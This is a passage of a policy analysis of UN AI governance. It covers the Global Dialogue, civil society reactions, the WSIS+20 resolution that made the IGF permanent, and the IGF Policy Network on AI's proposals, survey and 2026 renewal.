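The convergence on human rights may also be weaker than it looks. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The scholars saw more hope of firm commitments on access to AI technology, but found little in the statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

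Civil society groups welcomed the Dialogue but wanted more from it. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* commended the Co-Chairs for bringing in diverse stakeholders. Its contributors also wanted the Dialogue's summary to include red lines, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They asked for bans on social scoring, manipulative AI design, biometric mass surveillance and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction more dangerous. Two of these match the Policy Network's examples from May. If red lines reach a later UN text, they could not be credited to the network alone.

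Others had trouble taking part at all. Several organisations told the Global Network Initiative that they had no chance to engage, and described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the process as only "partly open" to civil society. These complaints support the network's earlier argument for a multistakeholder committee to help run the Dialogue. CADE's *Civil society submission calls for rights-based approach in global AI governance dialogue* reports that, before the Geneva meeting, some civil society groups had asked for such a structure, modelled on the IGF and its advisory group. Copying the IGF's design would not necessarily give the IGF itself a role.

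### The IGF's role before the second Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with the STI Forum. Its Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, took up their role in October 2026. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must lead the talks among governments on common understandings. Under the resolution, they must take account of "contributions from other stakeholders", but they can decide how.

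The IGF could be one place to collect those contributions. The civil society read-out encourages the Co-Chairs and the secretariat to attend the IGF's annual meeting and consult a wider range of people there. This is a far smaller request than housing the Dialogue in the IGF, and the Co-Chairs could agree to it without asking member states to change anything. Their first chance to hold such consultations is the Nairobi meeting.

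## What did the WSIS+20 review change for the IGF and the Policy Network?

Member states made the IGF permanent in the WSIS+20 review. They did not take up the Policy Network's offer to help with AI research and training, and the network still needs the MAG's approval each year.

The IGF's ten-year mandate dated from December 2015 and could have expired at the end of 2025. The Policy Network exists only as an IGF activity, so it would probably have ended too. Closure was never very likely, though, because the review's first full text, the Zero Draft, already provided for a permanent IGF. The harder questions were who would pay for the forum, what role governments would have in it, and whether states would give it any work on AI.

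The ambassadors of Kenya and Albania led the negotiations. According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr internet domain, states objected to several dozen paragraphs of the third revision, which they had received under a silence procedure, and then to the fourth revision, dated 13 December. The President of the General Assembly then stepped in. On 17 December, states adopted resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), without a vote.

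### The network's offer

The Zero Draft, which UN DESA published on 29 August, would have asked the Secretary-General to set up an AI research programme and a fellowship, both focused on developing countries. The fellowship would have prepared government officials to take part in global AI governance. Both had to run "within existing resources", meaning without new money.

The IGF Policy Network on AI welcomed these plans in a one-page reply and described itself as "well placed and ready to serve as a hub" for them. It mainly argued that it already existed, had held regular online meetings since 2023 and could reach local experts through the NRIs. It also mentioned the IGF's links with parliamentarians, judges and young people, and its own contacts with UN agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. The network also gave its views in the review's stakeholder consultations in October.

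The offer suited a plan that came without new money, but it was vague. The network did not suggest wording for the resolution or say what courses or research it would run and who would do the work. A fellowship needs people to choose the fellows, teach them and presumably cover their costs, which would be hard for a group of volunteers. The network also did not comment on the IGF's permanence or funding, although its own future depended on both.

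### How the AI passages changed

During the negotiations, states moved the research programme and the fellowship away from the Secretary-General, but not to the IGF. In the first revision, published on 7 November (UN DESA, 2025), they kept both requests and linked the research programme to the Scientific Panel. In the second, published on 3 December (UN DESA, 2025), they gave the task to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN agencies coordinate their AI work. By the fourth revision, published on 13 December (UN DESA, 2025), states were no longer requesting two new programmes outright, but asking the Working Group to find out first what already existed.

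The resolution has four paragraphs on AI:

- In paragraph 84, states "note" the approaches to AI governance in the Global Digital Compact. Earlier drafts had "reaffirmed" them.
- In paragraph 85, they encourage partnerships on AI training and on access to models, data and computing power.
- In paragraph 86, they call on the Working Group to map the UN's existing AI training, identify gaps and address them, for example through a fellowship and research programmes. It was to report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026.
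- In paragraph 87, they note the work to establish the Scientific Panel and welcome the start of the Global Dialogue.

None of these paragraphs mentions the IGF or the Policy Network. States told the Working Group to consult the "action line facilitators", the UN agencies responsible for the themes of WSIS, but no one outside the UN system.

According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), the G77 wanted the final text to include stronger commitments on AI training and the transfer of technology to developing countries, while the EU and others wanted to keep WSIS technology-neutral and consistent with the Compact. The result was a compromise closer to the EU's position. In Global Partners Digital's account, neither side's case concerned who should serve as a hub, which was the question the network was trying to answer.

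In paragraph 85, states promise to use "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" for AI training. This phrase is much more likely to come from the Compact, in which states made the same promise in 2024, than from the network's submission. It does resemble the network's offer, since the network had called itself an existing multistakeholder mechanism, and it entered the text in the second revision, after the network's submission. The network can still use the phrase to ask the Working Group for a role.

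### What the IGF gained

The IGF did much better in the section on internet governance:

| Subject | Zero Draft, August 2025 | Resolution 80/173, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status (paragraph 99) | Permanent forum | Permanent forum, with a UN DESA secretariat and "appropriate staffing and resources" |
| Policy networks (97) | Not named | Welcomed by name, as one type of IGF activity |
| Use of the IGF's results (100) | UN bodies should take them into account | Same |
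| Role of governments (101) | Wider participation, especially from developing countries | Also a dialogue among governments, with all stakeholders taking part |
| Intersessional work (102) | IGF should reinforce it | Same |
| Funding (103) | Secretary-General may make proposals | Secretary-General invited to submit a proposal during the Assembly's 2025–26 session |

The IGF's permanence was already in the Zero Draft when the Policy Network replied to it, so the network cannot be credited with that change. The mention of policy networks first appeared in the November revision, about a month after the network's submission, alongside two other types of IGF group, dynamic coalitions and best practice forums. The submission may have reminded the drafters that such groups existed, but the network had not asked them to name policy networks, and anyone familiar with the IGF could have suggested the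 list.

Paragraph 100 could help the network by giving its reports a recognised route into the UN system. The IGF must report the results of its intersessional work to relevant UN bodies, and states call on those bodies to take the results into account. The route is weak because a UN body can consider a report and then ignore it. States did not name the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue as recipients, although the phrase "relevant United Nations entities and processes" is broad enough to include them.

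The network will have another opportunity in 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Compact. Under paragraph 125, that review will draw on input from the IGF, among others. The network could then repeat its requests about how the Panel and the Dialogue work, but it would first have to persuade the rest of the IGF, which has many other interests in the Compact. It is also unclear how the IGF would decide what to submit, since it does not negotiate outcomes.

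The IGF's funding is much less certain than its status. Under the second revision, the Secretary-General would have proposed a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions, but the fourth revision no longer specified the mix. The final text promises a "stable and sustainable basis" without identifying the source of the money. Afnic welcomed the resolution but warned that the IGF's methods and funding still needed work. The Secretary-General was due to submit the proposal during the session that ended in September 2026, but it is unclear whether he did.

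### The dispute over a governmental segment

The most sensitive argument about the IGF came late. The second revision contained no special arrangement for governments, but the fourth, ten days later, included a request that the IGF work on a "segment" for dialogue among governments. Other stakeholders would have been free to take part.

Global Partners Digital does not name the states that proposed the segment, but it connects the dispute to a complaint from G77 members that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly make the decisions that affect developing countries. The fourth revision presented the segment as a way to bring in more participants from developing countries, and it might have given officials from those countries a stronger reason to attend.

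The EU and others wanted to protect the IGF's multistakeholder character. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, explains that they feared a separate government meeting could gradually turn the IGF into an intergovernmental organisation that negotiates texts. Some governments had pushed unsuccessfully for such a body since 2005. The fourth revision was much milder, giving governments no power to negotiate and excluding no one. But the critics worried about what a separate segment might become over several years, and the wording could not settle that.

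States dropped the word "segment" and agreed on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". They left the format to the IGF. In April 2026, UN DESA brought experts together in New York to discuss how to carry out the permanent mandate, as the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) records. Their report contains 68 recommendations, according to DENIC. For the dialogue, they advised adapting existing formats, such as the IGF's high-level sessions, instead of creating a new government track. In June, MAG members similarly expressed strong support for a "Government Dialogue" within the multistakeholder model, but had yet to define its objectives, according to the IGF.

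More government officials at the IGF would probably help the Policy Network. Its letter on the Compact failed partly because it needed a state to take up its wording, and a regular dialogue would give the Network's members a place to look for one.

### The network's case for a permanent role

While states were negotiating, the network was writing its 2025 policy brief, which came out in November. Unlike the earlier briefs, this one was about the network itself and how it could have more impact within the IGF and beyond.

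The IGF Policy Network on AI mainly asked to become a permanent, year-round AI track within the IGF, with "consistent resources". It argued that this would make it a "critical influence" on global AI decisions instead of only a place for discussion. It also wanted to coordinate AI work across the IGF's many groups without becoming a "bureaucratic coordination layer".

The brief suggested that the IGF as a whole, not the network alone, hold formal liaison arrangements or observer roles with outside bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The network could act as a "sounding board" on which international bodies test early ideas before turning them into rules. The sounding board role is one of the brief's better proposals because it needs no new powers and uses the network's varied membership. But it depends on those bodies wanting the advice, and the brief offers no evidence that any of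 them had asked for it.

In May 2026, participants in EuroDIG, the European regional forum on internet governance, suggested that the MAG and the Scientific Panel exchange non-voting liaisons. The MAG postponed its discussion of the idea. DENIC, which also argues for better links, notes that the Panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is the only Panel member with a background in internet governance. The Policy Network had asked for liaison with the Panel in early 2025, but the EuroDIG proposal is more specific.

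The brief also describes two practical tools: a set of "key messages" that summarises the network's earlier recommendations for members who speak at AI events, and a list of international AI forums where they could deliver them. The tools are sensible because members can represent the network at events they already plan to attend. However, they show activity more than influence, and the brief gives no examples of a forum changing its position after hearing the messages.

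The network lists eleven possible topics for future work, from healthcare and education to the combination of AI and quantum technology, though it also advises itself not to "cover every area". It describes the topics as suggestions from members, not a plan. With one consultant and a changing group of volunteers, it could probably cover only two or three of them well.

### What the survey can support

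The brief is based partly on the network's online survey, which was open from June to September 2025. Of the 24 respondents, 20 were taking part in IGF activities at the time.

The network circulated the survey through its own and the IGF's mailing lists, so it mostly reached people who already valued the forum. The questions also assumed that the IGF and the network should do more on AI. The network asked how to "maximize IGF's impact on AI topics" and what it could do to connect the IGF's communities, but not whether it should continue or whether another organisation would do the job better.

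A survey like this is useful for collecting ideas from people who know the network, and the brief mostly uses it that way, together with two public sessions and the monthly meetings. It cannot show how common a view is among the thousands of people who attend the IGF. Four responses from outside the IGF's activities provide almost no evidence of demand elsewhere, which the network would need to show if it wants governments or the Scientific Panel to rely on it. The brief's statement that the network's renewals reflect "bottom-up demand" fairly describes its members' enthusiasm, but the survey adds little support for a permanent AI track.

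### Renewal for 2026

The IGF's permanent status did not extend to the network. In paragraph 97, states welcomed policy networks as a type of activity but left the MAG to decide which ones to run. The network therefore had to seek approval again in 2026, months after the IGF became permanent.

The MAG approved four policy networks in June, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. Many of the more than 60 proposals covered similar ground, as the IGF acknowledged, so the competition was weaker than it might appear. According to the IGF (2026), the secretariat grouped the proposals into four clusters and recommended a lead proposal for each before the MAG chose. AI was so prominent that leaving it out would have been surprising.

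The secretariat's limit of four activities shows that the promise of "appropriate staffing and resources" had changed little by then. MAG members also broadly supported merging the best practice forums into the policy networks. DENIC sees this as a promotion that effectively makes the four networks IGF sub-organisations. The MAG approved the networks only for the 2026 programme, though DENIC may prove right if the MAG keeps renewing them. The AI network therefore now has fewer rivals for the secretariat's support, but it did not get the permanent track it had requested.

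Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, stayed on as co-facilitator of the Policy Network on AI, and Rajendra Pratap Gupta, who chairs the Digital First Foundation, joined him. In early July, the co-facilitators of all four networks had not yet begun preparing work plans, according to the IGF (2026), and the secretariat was recruiting consultants to start on 1 August. The AI network does not appear to have published a 2026 plan since then.

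The Nairobi meeting in December will be the IGF's first since it became permanent. Kenya originally proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence", but some MAG members wanted a clearer focus on the internet. The IGF lists the final theme as "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The change suggests that the IGF wants to discuss AI without becoming an AI forum, which may limit the Policy Network's role. The network also has less time to prepare for Nairobi than it had for its 2025 brief, which it worked on from January to November. This year, the consultants' planned start date was about four and a half months before the meeting.
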